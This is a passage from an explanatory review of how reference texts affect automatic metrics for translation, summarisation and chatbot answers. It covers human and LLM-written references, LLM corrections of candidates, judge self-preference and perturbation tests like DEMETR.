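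The researchers also aligned the words of each reference with the English source and measured how far the aligned words had moved. The average distance was 5.2 and 5.3 for the two translations and 6.4 and 6.9 for their paraphrases. This suggests that the paraphrases follow English word order less closely, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of word order from that of vocabulary.

### Building a system with the new references

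Correlation with ratings of finished systems does not show whether paraphrased references are useful to a developer, who might try many variants, keep the highest-scoring one and end up with a system that exploits some quirk of the paraphrases. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* by developing an English–German system twice. They followed the design steps of the winning 2019 entry and decided what to keep at each step, once using ordinary BLEU and once using BLEU with paraphrased references.

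The two scores often disagreed. On test sentences from 2019 that were originally written in English, back-translation lowered ordinary BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 but raised the paraphrase score from 12.6 to 13.1. Combining the predictions of four models raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the paraphrase score from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours average, common phrasing shared by all of them.

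The system chosen with ordinary references scored 45.0 BLEU and the one chosen with paraphrases scored 39.8, so most developers would have discarded the second. But when professional linguists compared the two on 1,000 sentences, they rated the second higher for quality, with an average of 4.72 against 4.27 on a scale up to 6. In a separate comparison of fluency, they preferred the second system 63.8% of the time and the first 27.2%.

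This is better evidence than the correlations, because the paraphrases were used to choose a system before anyone had rated it, and raters then preferred that system. The ordinary references covered sentences from both languages, while the paraphrases covered only those originally in English. This difference probably did not determine the result, because ordinary BLEU on the English-original half alone would also have favoured the system that people liked less.

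In the German-original half of the 2019 data, the English source is a translation and the reference is original German text. On those sentences, ordinary BLEU scored the paraphrase-tuned system higher, by 44.0 to 41.2. This matches the result with paraphrased references, as the translationese explanation predicts, though the sentences were different too.

Both studies come from overlapping teams at Google and cover one translation direction. Evaluations with second references in other languages soon followed, beginning with *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020). The question remains unsettled, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence on reference quality as conflicting.

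### Four grades of Czech reference

In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) asked how much one should pay for a reference. They used part of the 2020 English–Czech news test, which had four human translations of different quality, here called R1 to R4. R1 and R2 came from standard translation agencies, R3 from a better agency, and R4 from academic specialists in translation who aimed for the best translation achievable. R1 was the worst, and appeared to be largely an edited version of the output of one of the systems under test.

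Unlike Freitag and colleagues, they measured agreement at the segment level. For each source sentence, they took pairs of machine translations whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100 and checked whether the metric also gave the higher score to the translation that humans rated higher. They report the results as a version of Kendall's tau.

| Reference | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET (2022 version) |
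|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, standard agency | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.159 | 0.189 |
| R2, standard agency | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| R3, better agency | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.199 | 0.191 |
| R4, academic specialists | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.192 |

The overlap metrics agree least with human judgement when they use the worst reference, but they don't agree most when they use the most expensive one. Zouhar and Bojar attribute this to the specialists, who restructured sentences to avoid translationese and to let Czech word order show which information was new and which was already known. The machine translations mostly kept the English structure, so good ones often failed to match the specialists' wording.

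All the BLEU figures are very low, so even the best human reference did not make BLEU a good metric for single sentences. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.082 is an agreement rate of 54.1%, and 0.109 is 55.5%. With the best reference, BLEU therefore agrees with human judgement on only one or two more comparisons in a hundred than with the worst. A 2020 version of COMET that uses no reference reached a tau of 0.171 on the same data.

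For one headline in the test set, "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", Zouhar and Bojar had 13 acceptable Czech references. They scored one machine translation against each, and its BLEU ranged from 10 to 100. The reference that gave 10 was the best human translation, with a freer construction that began with "Europe's elite". The COMET score also varied, from 78 to 131 on COMET's own scale.

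Eleven people, including bilingual laypeople, translation students and professionals, then revised the four references. Editing helped in most cases, and it helped the worst reference most. After professional editing, BLEU's tau with R1 rose from 0.082 to 0.118, higher than with the unedited R3. Professionals' edits did not always help more than laypeople's. Averaged over the metrics, laypeople's edits of R3 and R4 raised tau by 0.011, while professionals' edits raised it by 0.004 and 0.002. The differences and the data set are so small that the order of the editors could easily be due to chance.

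As with the German paraphrases, the scores fell while their reliability rose. BLEU, averaged over the editors, fell from 37.1 to 31.0 when edited versions of R3 replaced the original.

Combining several references helped more than improving a single one. Scoring each translation separately against all four references and averaging the results raised BLEU's tau to 0.134. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from the pool of originals and edited versions, agreement with human judgement improved noticeably up to about seven references per sentence and hardly at all after that.

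### Poor and competing references for summaries

Summaries of the same article differ more than translations of the same sentence, because summarisers must also decide what content to include. Many summarisation datasets also took their references from the web. In the widely used CNN/DailyMail dataset, the reference summaries are the highlights that the news sites published with each article, and some of these contain facts missing from the article or point to other stories.

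Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, replaced poor reference summaries with new ones by freelance writers. They argue that the poor references had led earlier studies to underestimate how well people summarise. Raters judged the LLM summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'. The experiment improved the comparison between people and machines, which is different from making ROUGE more accurate.

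*References Matter* measured the quality gap by scoring the original CNN/DailyMail highlights as if they were machine output, against ten newer summaries that crowd workers had written under guidelines. On the n-gram metrics, the highlights scored below every machine system in all cases but one. A developer who used the highlights as references would have been measuring closeness to texts that scored below the systems on those same metrics. The result depends on using overlap metrics, since the highlights scored higher than nearly all the older systems on BLEURT.

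Even careful human references differ considerably from one another. When the researchers scored each human summary against all the others of the same article, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100 on the three datasets they used. On the news data, the ROUGE-1 scores for one article's human summaries typically spanned about 35 points, while the scores for all its machine summaries together spanned less than 20.

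These differences would matter little if they averaged out over a dataset. To test whether they do, the researchers picked one human reference at random for each article, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. They then computed Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings. A value of 1 means the choice of reference never changes the order.

| Metric | News, 20 systems | Twelve genres, 4 LLMs | Very short news summaries, 4 LLMs |
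|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.38 means that BLEU orders about 31% of system pairs differently under two equally legitimate sets of references. The figure is 19% for ROUGE-L and 12% for METEOR. Many papers have reported differences between summarisers on datasets with one reference per article, and some of those differences would have reversed with another writer's summaries as references.

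The columns with four LLMs need more caution, since four systems make only six pairs and one reversal lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. BERTScore's 0.17 is easy to explain, because with all the references its scores for the four models ranged only from 90.17 to 90.40, and a tiny change could reorder them. The high values in the last column may come from the 75-character limit on summaries. That dataset is also the largest, with 489 articles against 100 and 48 in the others.

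A metric can also be stable without being accurate. For example, one that ranked systems alphabetically would get a perfect stability score of 1. BLEURT was among the most stable metrics with a single reference, but on the older systems it generally agreed less well than ROUGE with human ratings of individual summaries.

Adding references made the rankings more stable. It also raised the metrics' correlation with human ratings of single summaries, but only for the 16 systems from 2017 to 2019. For the four LLMs, it made no difference or lowered the correlation slightly.

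The human ratings suggest that this is because the references were only about as good as the LLM summaries. On average the human summaries scored 4.54 out of 5 for coherence and 4.70 for fluency, in each case lower than three of the four LLMs. They ranked higher on consistency with the source (4.48, lower only than GPT-4o) and on relevance (4.22, lower than two). Raters picked a given human summary as the best of its group 9% of the time and as the worst 10%. When a candidate is as good as the reference, a difference between them is little guide to which is better, and adding four more references of the same standard does not change that. The LLMs' ratings were also very close together, which lowers the correlation whatever the reference.

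### What a good reference is

The experiments support only up to a point the usual view that a good reference is accurate and well written. R1, the worst Czech translation, was the worst reference for the overlap metrics, and choosing the better of two German translations for each sentence raised BLEU's tau to 0.78, from 0.72 and 0.76 for the two translations used alone. But the paraphrase of the original German reference gave a slightly higher tau, although its adequacy was 81.8, lower than that of either translation. Raising adequacy from 81.8 to 95.3 did not improve tau further.

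The adequacy ratings may be somewhat unfair to the paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues note that a translation with the same structure as the source is easier to check, and they suspect that raters reward this. The Czech case does not depend on such ratings. The specialists' version was meant to be the best achievable translation, yet it came second to a good commercial one on most metrics.

For an overlap metric, a useful reference has to meet two further conditions. Its wording must not favour one kind of system for reasons unrelated to quality, as translationese does, and it must resemble good candidates closely enough for their correct phrases to match. Freer rephrasing reduces this bias but also makes correct phrases less likely to match. The German paraphrases and the specialists' Czech both moved away from the source structure, but only the German paraphrases helped.

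The best compromise therefore depends on the systems under test. Zouhar and Bojar expect their specialists' translations to become more useful as LLMs produce less translationese. They also cite a 2008 study by Hamon and Mostefa in which reference quality played no important role in some settings, and think it matters more now because current systems are much better.

Plain errors in references are fairly common. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at expert annotations of WMT references from 2022 to 2024 and found at least one error in 19% to 87% of segments, depending on the language pair. When a reference is fluent, readers who don't check the source can miss such errors.

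They also tried to measure how much errors in a reference lower scores, using a 2024 English–German set with two human references. They treated one reference as a candidate translation and kept the 288 segments in which experts had found no errors in it. The average chrF score for these translations was 59.9 where the other reference was also free of errors and 52.2 where it contained an error. The reference errors may not explain the whole drop, because scores from a metric that doesn't use the reference also fell on the same segments, so these were probably harder to translate.

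Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.14 with clean references to −0.16 with flawed ones. This result deserves little weight because they kept only translations without a marked error, which leaves hardly any difference in quality for a metric to detect.

### Why the studies disagree about several references

Freitag and colleagues found that using more references did not help on German. BLEU's tau was 0.75 with both ordinary translations together, 0.79 with both paraphrases, and 0.75 with all four, no better than with the best single reference of each kind. However, Zouhar and Bojar recommend up to seven references, and the summarisation results also support using several, at least for older systems.

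Much of the conflict disappears if one separates two kinds of error. Suppose that a metric's score for one output is

score = q + b + e

where q is the true quality, b is a bonus that a system gets for sharing the reference's habits, and e is the accident of whether this particular reference happens to use the same words. At the system level, one averages over n sentences. If the accidents are independent, their standard deviation falls by a factor of √n, which for 1,997 sentences is about 45. The bonus b does not shrink at all. More references with the same habits can then do little good, because they reduce an error that is already small. Paraphrases help because they reduce b, even if they make e larger.

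Segment-level scores are not averaged over sentences, so e is large and additional references are valuable. Averaging the scores from m independent references divides e by √m. Seven references would cut e to 38% of its original size and an eighth only to 35%, which fits the levelling-off that Zouhar and Bojar observed. Real references overlap in wording, so the true gain is smaller.

The same reasoning applies to some other results. In *ParBLEU*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added up to 100 machine-made paraphrases and found no systematic gain overall, but agreement improved at the segment level, especially for translation into English. The summarisation test in *References Matter* had only 100 news articles, so chance effects would have averaged out less than over 1,997 sentences, and more references usually improved even the system-level correlation. According to Zouhar and Bojar,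 Bojar and others found in 2013 that 3,000 sentences with one reference were worth about as much as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven.

This explanation is still inferred from separate results. Zouhar and Bojar had too little data for a system-level test, and Freitag and colleagues did not report a segment-level one. Testing the same German paraphrases, or the same Czech translations, at both levels would check it directly.

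The studies also combined references in different ways. BLEU credits a match with any of the references. Most matches with the paraphrases were also matches with the ordinary translations, so adding paraphrases changed almost nothing, and the translationese matches still counted. A paraphrased reference therefore helps only if it replaces the ordinary one.

Zouhar and Bojar instead computed a separate score for each reference and took either the average or the maximum. For BLEU with all four Czech references, the average (0.134) and the maximum (0.137) were about equally good. For BLEURT, the average (0.202) was slightly better than the best single reference (0.199), and the maximum (0.197) was slightly worse. With ROUGE, *References Matter* found that averaging gave more stable rankings than the maximum, especially with many references. The maximum depends only on the closest reference,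 so a chance resemblance can determine the score. Averaging uses every reference, but it lowers the score of a good summary that differs from most of them.

Zouhar and Bojar simulated the trade-off between better references and more references under a fixed budget, pricing R1 to R4 at 1, 1, 2 and 3 units per sentence. When the budget was two or three times the cost of the cheapest full set, buying better references for some sentences worked better than buying a second reference for every sentence. Buying several references per sentence was better only with a larger budget. Mixing references of different quality in one test set did no harm, and agreement with human judgement rose roughly in proportion to the share of better references.

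## Experiments with references written by language models

Good human references are expensive, but language models can write references cheaply. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to 50,000 prompts, or about half a cent each. Researchers have used models to reword a human reference, to write a new answer that serves as the reference, and to correct the candidate so that the corrected text becomes its reference. The content of a reworded reference comes from a person, while the content of a new answer comes from the model. A correction depends on the model's assessment of the candidate being scored.

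### Rewording a human reference

Freitag and colleagues had linguists paraphrase German references by hand. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, instead used GPT-3.5 to write ten versions of every reference. Each version followed a different instruction, such as to change the sentence structure, use synonyms or write less formally. They kept the original, scored each candidate against each of the eleven texts, and took the highest score.

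The main test used expert-rated translations from the 2022 WMT contest. The table gives results with the original reference alone and then with the ten rewordings added. The second column gives the agreement rate on pairs of systems over all three translation directions, and the others give Kendall's tau for single segments.

| Metric | Pairs of systems | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian |
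|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% → 77.7% | 0.145 → 0.194 | 0.169 → 0.193 | 0.140 → 0.179 |
| chrF | 75.9% → 78.5% | 0.147 → 0.191 | 0.214 → 0.245 | 0.168 → 0.216 |
| BERTScore | 77.4% → 82.1% | 0.316 → 0.342 | 0.232 → 0.259 | 0.192 → 0.235 |
| BLEURT | 84.7% → 84.7% | 0.361 → 0.377 | 0.344 → 0.347 | 0.359 → 0.371 |
| COMET | 82.8% → 83.9% | 0.356 → 0.368 | 0.343 → 0.350 | 0.372 → 0.385 |

BLEU, chrF and BERTScore improved the most. The trained metrics, which already tolerate paraphrase, changed little. Even with eleven references, BLEU ranked systems less accurately than BLEURT did with one. It also remained weak on single sentences, where its tau of 0.194 means that, ignoring ties, it agreed with human judgements about 60% of the time, up from 57%.

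PEGASUS, an older and smaller paraphrasing model, raised BLEU's segment-level tau for Chinese–English to 0.182, about three quarters of the full improvement. The varied instructions helped in English, where just asking GPT-3.5 ten times to paraphrase gave only 0.176. In German and Russian, the simple request worked at least as well as the varied instructions for BLEU.

Some of the instructions can introduce errors, since changing the tense of a sentence can change its meaning. When Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check the rewordings, it classified 94.6% of them as having the same meaning. Discarding the rest barely changed BLEU's tau (0.192 instead of 0.194). They suspect that bad rewordings do little harm because the highest score usually comes from a good one. But a bad rewording can still do harm if a candidate makes the same mistake. In the medicine example, if the model had turned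 "no less likely" into "far less likely", a candidate with that error would have received a perfect score. If the original reference contains an error, rewording is more likely to repeat it in ten new versions than to fix it.

Averaging the scores worked much worse than taking the maximum. BLEU's tau for Chinese–English fell to 0.166 and chrF's to 0.105, which is lower than chrF's tau with the original reference alone. With Zouhar and Bojar's Czech translations, averaging and taking the maximum had worked about equally well for BLEU. Averaging probably did worse here because some of the rewordings deliberately depart from the normal tone or style, and it penalises a good translation for not resembling them.

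The system-level gain is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Neither the machine paraphrases of Bawden and colleagues nor the human paraphrases in German had reliably helped when added to the ordinary reference. Tang and colleagues also kept the ordinary reference but saw a clear gain. Taking the maximum does not explain this, because BLEU's built-in method for several references did slightly better, at 78.5%. The studies differed in languages, systems and number of rewordings, so the cause is unclear.

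Adding more rewordings continued to help, especially for the overlap metrics, but Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than about 20 may not be worthwhile. They also warn that the method may fail in fields such as finance and biomedicine, where replacing a technical term can make the reference wrong.

### Writing a fresh answer

Most requests to a chatbot have no human reference to reword, so Chang and colleagues used answers written by language models as references. They took the requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. From a random sample, they removed ties and very short or long texts, and kept the 889 prompts that all nine of the models writing references had answered. They then counted how often BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user had preferred.

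For comparison, they tested two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score an answer without a reference, and a rule that always picks the longer answer. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference from Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
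| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model (8B) | 76.7% |
| Reward model (27B) | 75.6% or 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues give the larger reward model's agreement rate as 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their results, so BLEU trails it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 pairs, an agreement rate near 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way. BLEU beats the length rule by much more than that, but its deficit against the reward models and the gain from using five good references instead of one are both too small to be sure of.

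The experiment also changed the writers along with the number of references. The two-reference set came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and the larger sets added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max, always in that order. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a better writer. The choice of writer matters, since references from the 0.5B model made BLEU less accurate than the length rule. But a capable writer is not enough, because Gemini's references did worse than Claude's, probably because they were so much longer than the answers.

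The length rule is an important comparison because even Claude's references were longer than the answers, so BLEU's brevity penalty also tends to favour the longer answer. But BLEU with five references was right on about 80 more pairs than the length rule, and neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision achieved high agreement alone, so the shared wording must contribute something.

Two of their examples suggest that a good reference contains facts and formatting that a good answer is likely to contain too. One user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference, and its BLEU score was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. Another user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the verdict in JSON, a structured data format. Both answers called the advice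 fraudulent, but the one in JSON had the higher BLEU score. These examples illustrate BLEU's successes but don't show how often it succeeds for such reasons.

BLEU's accuracy also depended on the type of request. On a larger set of 18,219 Arena pairs, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the same mathematical expression can be written in many ways, and possibly to a tokeniser that handles equations badly. Another likely reason is that a single wrong number can make a mathematical answer wrong but lowers its BLEU score only slightly, about as much as a missing "not" does.

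With a single Claude reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU and reward model scores, after putting them on the same scale, gave better agreement than either alone. Their errors must therefore differ in part, so BLEU is useful even to someone who already has a reward model.

### Human and model references for the same instructions

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared human-written and model-written references. They collected 438 instructions with human-written answers, covering 11 tasks from brainstorming to fact checking. For each instruction, they took answers from four of 32 models and paired each with an answer from Llama 3.1 405B, making 1,752 pairs. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer.

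The design removes most of the advantage of favouring long answers, because two of the four answers were longer than Llama's and two were shorter. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with people only 43.1% of the time. Annotators could also declare a tie, so these figures are not on the same scale as those from Chatbot Arena. Choosing at random agreed with the majority of three annotators 48.2% of the time, and the remaining annotator agreed with that majority 67.0% of the time.

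The table gives agreement rates, in per cent, for ROUGE and an embedding metric that compares the texts' vectors, both using human-written references. The LLM judge is Llama 3.1 70B, which was given no reference.

| Task | ROUGE | Embedding metric | LLM judge | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
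| Extraction | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Free writing | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Summarisation | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Combining several documents | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 62.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 74.3 |
| All | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.0 |

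Over all tasks, ROUGE closed about 64% of the gap between random choice and a human annotator. It agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4 did when GPT-4 judged without a reference (59.4%). ROUGE was about as reliable as a person on questions about a given text, rewriting and fact checking, but no better than chance on classification. Each task has only about 160 pairs on average, so the figures for individual tasks have a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and small differences between them could be due to chance.

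Lyu and colleagues then replaced the human references with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. ROUGE and the embedding metric agreed with human judgements more often, but the LLM judges agreed with them less often. Lyu and colleagues attribute the simpler metrics' improvement to style, because models write more like each other than like people.

The opposite result for judges also makes sense, because a judge can use the facts in a human answer even if the candidates express them quite differently, whereas ROUGE needs the same words. Human references raised Llama 70B's agreement from 66.2% to 67.9% and GPT-4's from 59.4% to 62.6%, but lowered the smallest judge's. The best reference therefore depends on the evaluator, and GPT-4 Turbo's answer can be better for ROUGE even where the human answer contains more useful information.

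### Correcting the candidate

A fresh answer may still have little in common with a good candidate. A reference made by correcting the candidate avoids this problem. The idea goes back to 2006, when Snover and colleagues proposed the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor who knows the intended meaning makes as few changes as possible to a machine translation until it is correct and fluent. The score is then

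HTER = edits / words in the corrected text

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase.

In the medicine example, candidate A needs one edit, the insertion of "not", so its HTER is 1/11, or 0.09. Candidate B is already correct, so its HTER is 0 (lower is better). BLEU also ranks B above A if it scores each candidate against its own corrected version, with 0.71 for A and 1 for B. The false variant of B, with "far less" instead of "no less", now scores 0.76, whereas it tied with B when scored against the two earlier references. However, someone has to edit every output of every system.

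In RevisEval, a method from 2025, a language model does the editing. To rate a single output, the model revises it and a metric measures how similar the output is to the revision. To compare two answers, the program picks one at random, the model revises it with the other in view, and the metric scores both answers against the revision. RevisEval's developers also tried combining both answers in one revision, but this tended to produce an illogical mixture. Revising each answer separately did not work well either, because the revised text had too little in common with the other answer.

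The random choice prevents a systematic bias but adds noise. The prompt tells the model to return an answer unchanged if it is good enough. The chosen answer then matches the reference perfectly and wins, even if the other is better, so the metric is right only 50% of the time in these pairs. If this happens in half of all pairs and the metric is right in 80% of the rest, its overall agreement rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%.

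RevisEval's developers first measured how the metrics did with human references. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Metric | Data-to-text | Translation | Summaries | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| METEOR | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Using GPT-4's corrections as references improved all four metrics on every task. For summaries, ROUGE rose from 0.15 to 0.20 and BERTScore from 0.24 to 0.29. For story endings, ROUGE rose from 0.02 to 0.17, while BERTScore rose only from 0.24 to 0.26.

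One of the stories shows why overlap with a human ending is a poor measure of quality. It begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human ending, he chokes at a party and eventually spits out the piece. In the candidate, he drops some apples he brought from class. The two endings share almost no content, so ROUGE has nothing useful to compare. GPT-4's correction keeps the candidate's plot and repairs its clumsy sentences, so ROUGE can measure how much repair it needed. But a dull ending without mistakes may need no repair, so this kind of score detects faults better than merit.

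The developers also compared corrections with ten rewordings of the human reference, the method of Tang and colleagues. For summaries, the rewordings came close to the corrections, with 0.18 for ROUGE and 0.28 for BERTScore. For story endings, ROUGE stayed at 0.02, because ten rewordings of a plot about choking are still unrelated to one about dropped apples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rewordings, because the developers averaged their scores instead of taking the maximum.

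Another test used pairs of chatbot answers, with references written by Llama 3.1 8B after training on GPT-4's corrections. The pairs came from three datasets, with 1,284 expert comparisons from MT-Bench, 501 pairs from AlpacaFarm with four annotators each, and 419 pairs from LLMBar. Many of the LLMBar pairs were built so that the worse answer looks better. The figures are agreement rates in per cent.

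| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, Llama's corrections | 64.5 | 63.9 | 51.6 | 60.0 |
| ROUGE, Llama's corrections | 62.0 | 63.5 | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| METEOR, Llama's corrections | 66.4 | 67.7 | 46.3 | 60.1 |
| BERTScore, Llama's corrections | 62.3 | 62.3 | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Llama as judge, no reference | 67.4 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4 as judge, no reference | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 74.9 |

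The metrics do better than chance on ordinary pairs but not on LLMBar, where the margin of error is about 5 points. Corrections from Llama therefore did not enable the metrics to distinguish good answers from ones that only look good. GPT-4 does better than chance on LLMBar.

Corrections are most useful where the existing reference is unlike the candidate. RevisEval measured this similarity with BERTScore on a scale up to 100. For translation, human references scored 65 and corrections 63, and GPT-4 judged about equally well with either. For story endings, human references scored 13 and corrections 28. Compared with using no reference, human references made GPT-4 a worse judge of story endings, and corrections made it a slightly better one.

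### How much of the judging the corrector does

When a language model writes the reference by correcting the answer being scored, it is unclear how much of the agreement with human judgement is due to the metric. The model has to identify the errors in the answer before it can correct them, and BLEU then mostly counts the changes, as HTER does.

The results for pairs fit this reading. With Llama's corrections, the four metrics had average accuracies between 59.0% and 60.1%, and Llama as a judge averaged 59.9%. A majority vote of several metrics reached 61.4%, an improvement small enough to be chance. When GPT-4 made the corrections instead, the metrics came close to GPT-4's accuracy as a judge. The strength of the model seems to matter much more than the choice of metric.

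A test on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, shows the limits of the model's knowledge more directly. The test paired wrong answers with versions that GPT-4o had corrected using the official solutions. GPT-4 Turbo, judging without a reference or the solution, chose the right answer 68.6% of the time. When it used its own fresh answer as a reference, this fell to 55.8%, presumably because that answer was often wrong. With a corrected answer as the reference, it was 69.2%, almost the same as with none. The test used an LLM judge, but BLEU would be even less likely to detect a false reference.

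Writing a correction can bring out knowledge that a model does not use when it only gives a verdict. On LLMBar, GPT-4 as a judge was right 79.0% of the time with its own corrections as references, compared with 72.6% without a reference. A majority vote over three verdicts without a reference reached only 74.9%, so the extra computation does not account for the whole gain. This is a good reason to have a model write a correction before it judges, but it is little evidence about BLEU, because GPT-4 gave the verdicts.

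Any bias in how a model judges answers can also affect how it corrects them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. If a model also makes fewer changes when it corrects answers from its own family, BLEU will give those answers higher scores, and the scores will look like neutral counts of matching words. This effect is only suspected, because the study measured scores and not corrections.

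This objection applies much less to fresh answers, such as the references in the Arena study. The models wrote those references without seeing the candidates, so they could not have chosen between the candidates in advance. The 74.2% is therefore better evidence that overlap itself carries information about quality.

### Favouring the reference writer's style

A newly written reference can still favour answers whose style resembles its writer's. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) gives evidence that language models have such personal styles and that overlap metrics can detect them. In the study, Gemini, GPT and Claude models wrote test material for translation from Bemba and Aymara into English. A measure based on chrF showed that each model's source texts resembled its own other texts more than those of other models, even when the topics were entirely different. Tests written by a model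 also favoured that model, even when it wrote only the texts to be translated and not the references.

Whether a reference in a language model's style does harm depends on which candidates share that style. As before, a metric's score is the sum of true quality (q), a bonus for sharing the reference's habits (b) and accidents of wording (e). If all candidates share the habits of language models to the same degree, b is the same for each and cancels out when they are compared. A reference in that style can then reduce e, because candidates are more likely to express correct content in the reference's words. This would explain why ROUGE did better with GPT-4 Turbo's references in the *HREF* experiment, where every candidate came from a model.

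The bonus no longer cancels out if one candidate comes from a person, or from a model closely related to the one that wrote the references. Lyu and colleagues found a strong preference of this kind in LLM judges, all of which favoured model-written answers in direct comparisons with human ones. Tang and colleagues provide a small piece of contrary evidence for reference-based metrics. They tested pairs of image captions, one written by a person and one by a machine. When they added GPT-3.5's rewordings to the references, agreement with human judgement rose for every metric except BERTScore, which fell slightly. But the captions came from a 2015 dataset, and captioning systems then did not write like GPT-3.5.

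In the Arena study, no model wrote references for its own answers, because the reference writers were newer than the models being evaluated. Using five writers from five companies should also reduce the effect of any one model's habits, though not of habits that all the models share. Some candidate answers came from older models by the same companies, so a further test could check whether references favour answers from their own company's models. It could count how often BLEU scores an old Claude answer that users rejected above the one they preferred, first with a Claude reference and then with a reference from another company.

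An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing reference writers from outside the model families under test. For translation, Kanojia and colleagues select references from a pool of outputs and edit some of them. They record which system and prompt produced each reference, along with the other outputs in the pool and their scores. Others can use this record to test whether a system does better on the segments for which it supplied the reference.

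### Older answers and closer contests

The Arena votes date from 2023, when the quality of chatbots varied widely, and the best models that wrote references were about two years newer. Chang and colleagues also removed ties, which are likely to be the closest pairs. All of this makes the comparison easier than one between two strong current models.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference in quality between two answers, and e that of the metric's error in measuring it. If both follow a normal distribution and users always choose the better answer, then

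agreement rate = 1/2 + arctan(s / e) / π

An agreement rate of 74.2% corresponds to differences in quality (s) about 0.95 times as large as the error (e). If the error stayed the same, the rate would drop to 64% with differences half as large and to 57% with differences a quarter as large. A reward model's agreement rate would also drop, so BLEU might keep its rank while becoming much less useful for choosing between two models.

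The *HREF* experiment is a partial check because its answers came from newer models and were balanced for length. ROUGE still did clearly better than chance. However, many of the models in its pool were much weaker than Llama 3.1 405B, so not all the pairs were close in quality. The LLM summaries that Casola and colleagues tested were closer in quality, and the metrics barely correlated with human ratings of them.

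Newer language models can write better references for evaluating older or smaller models, but a developer comparing the strongest available models has no stronger model to write the references. A model might still write a better reference than its usual answer if it had extra information, such as a verified solution. Someone can often supply one for a mathematics problem or a factual question, but there may be no such solution for a story or a piece of advice.

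## Tests with deliberately altered text

An agreement rate shows how often a metric is right, but not which errors it misses. To find those, researchers make one known change to a good text and score both versions against the same reference. The score should fall if the change is an error and stay about the same if it is harmless. A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still fail such a test, because an error that occurs in one output out of a hundred hardly affects a correlation.

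### Single errors in translations

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, a set of 31,000 such examples for translation into English. They took 100 sentences in each of ten languages, translated them with Google Translate, corrected serious errors by hand, and then altered the translations in 35 ways. Some changes were trivial, such as deleting the final full stop. Others reversed or falsified the meaning, such as changing "unable to relieve the pain" to "unable to relieve the pleasure", or changing the year a consulate opened from 1979 to 1997.

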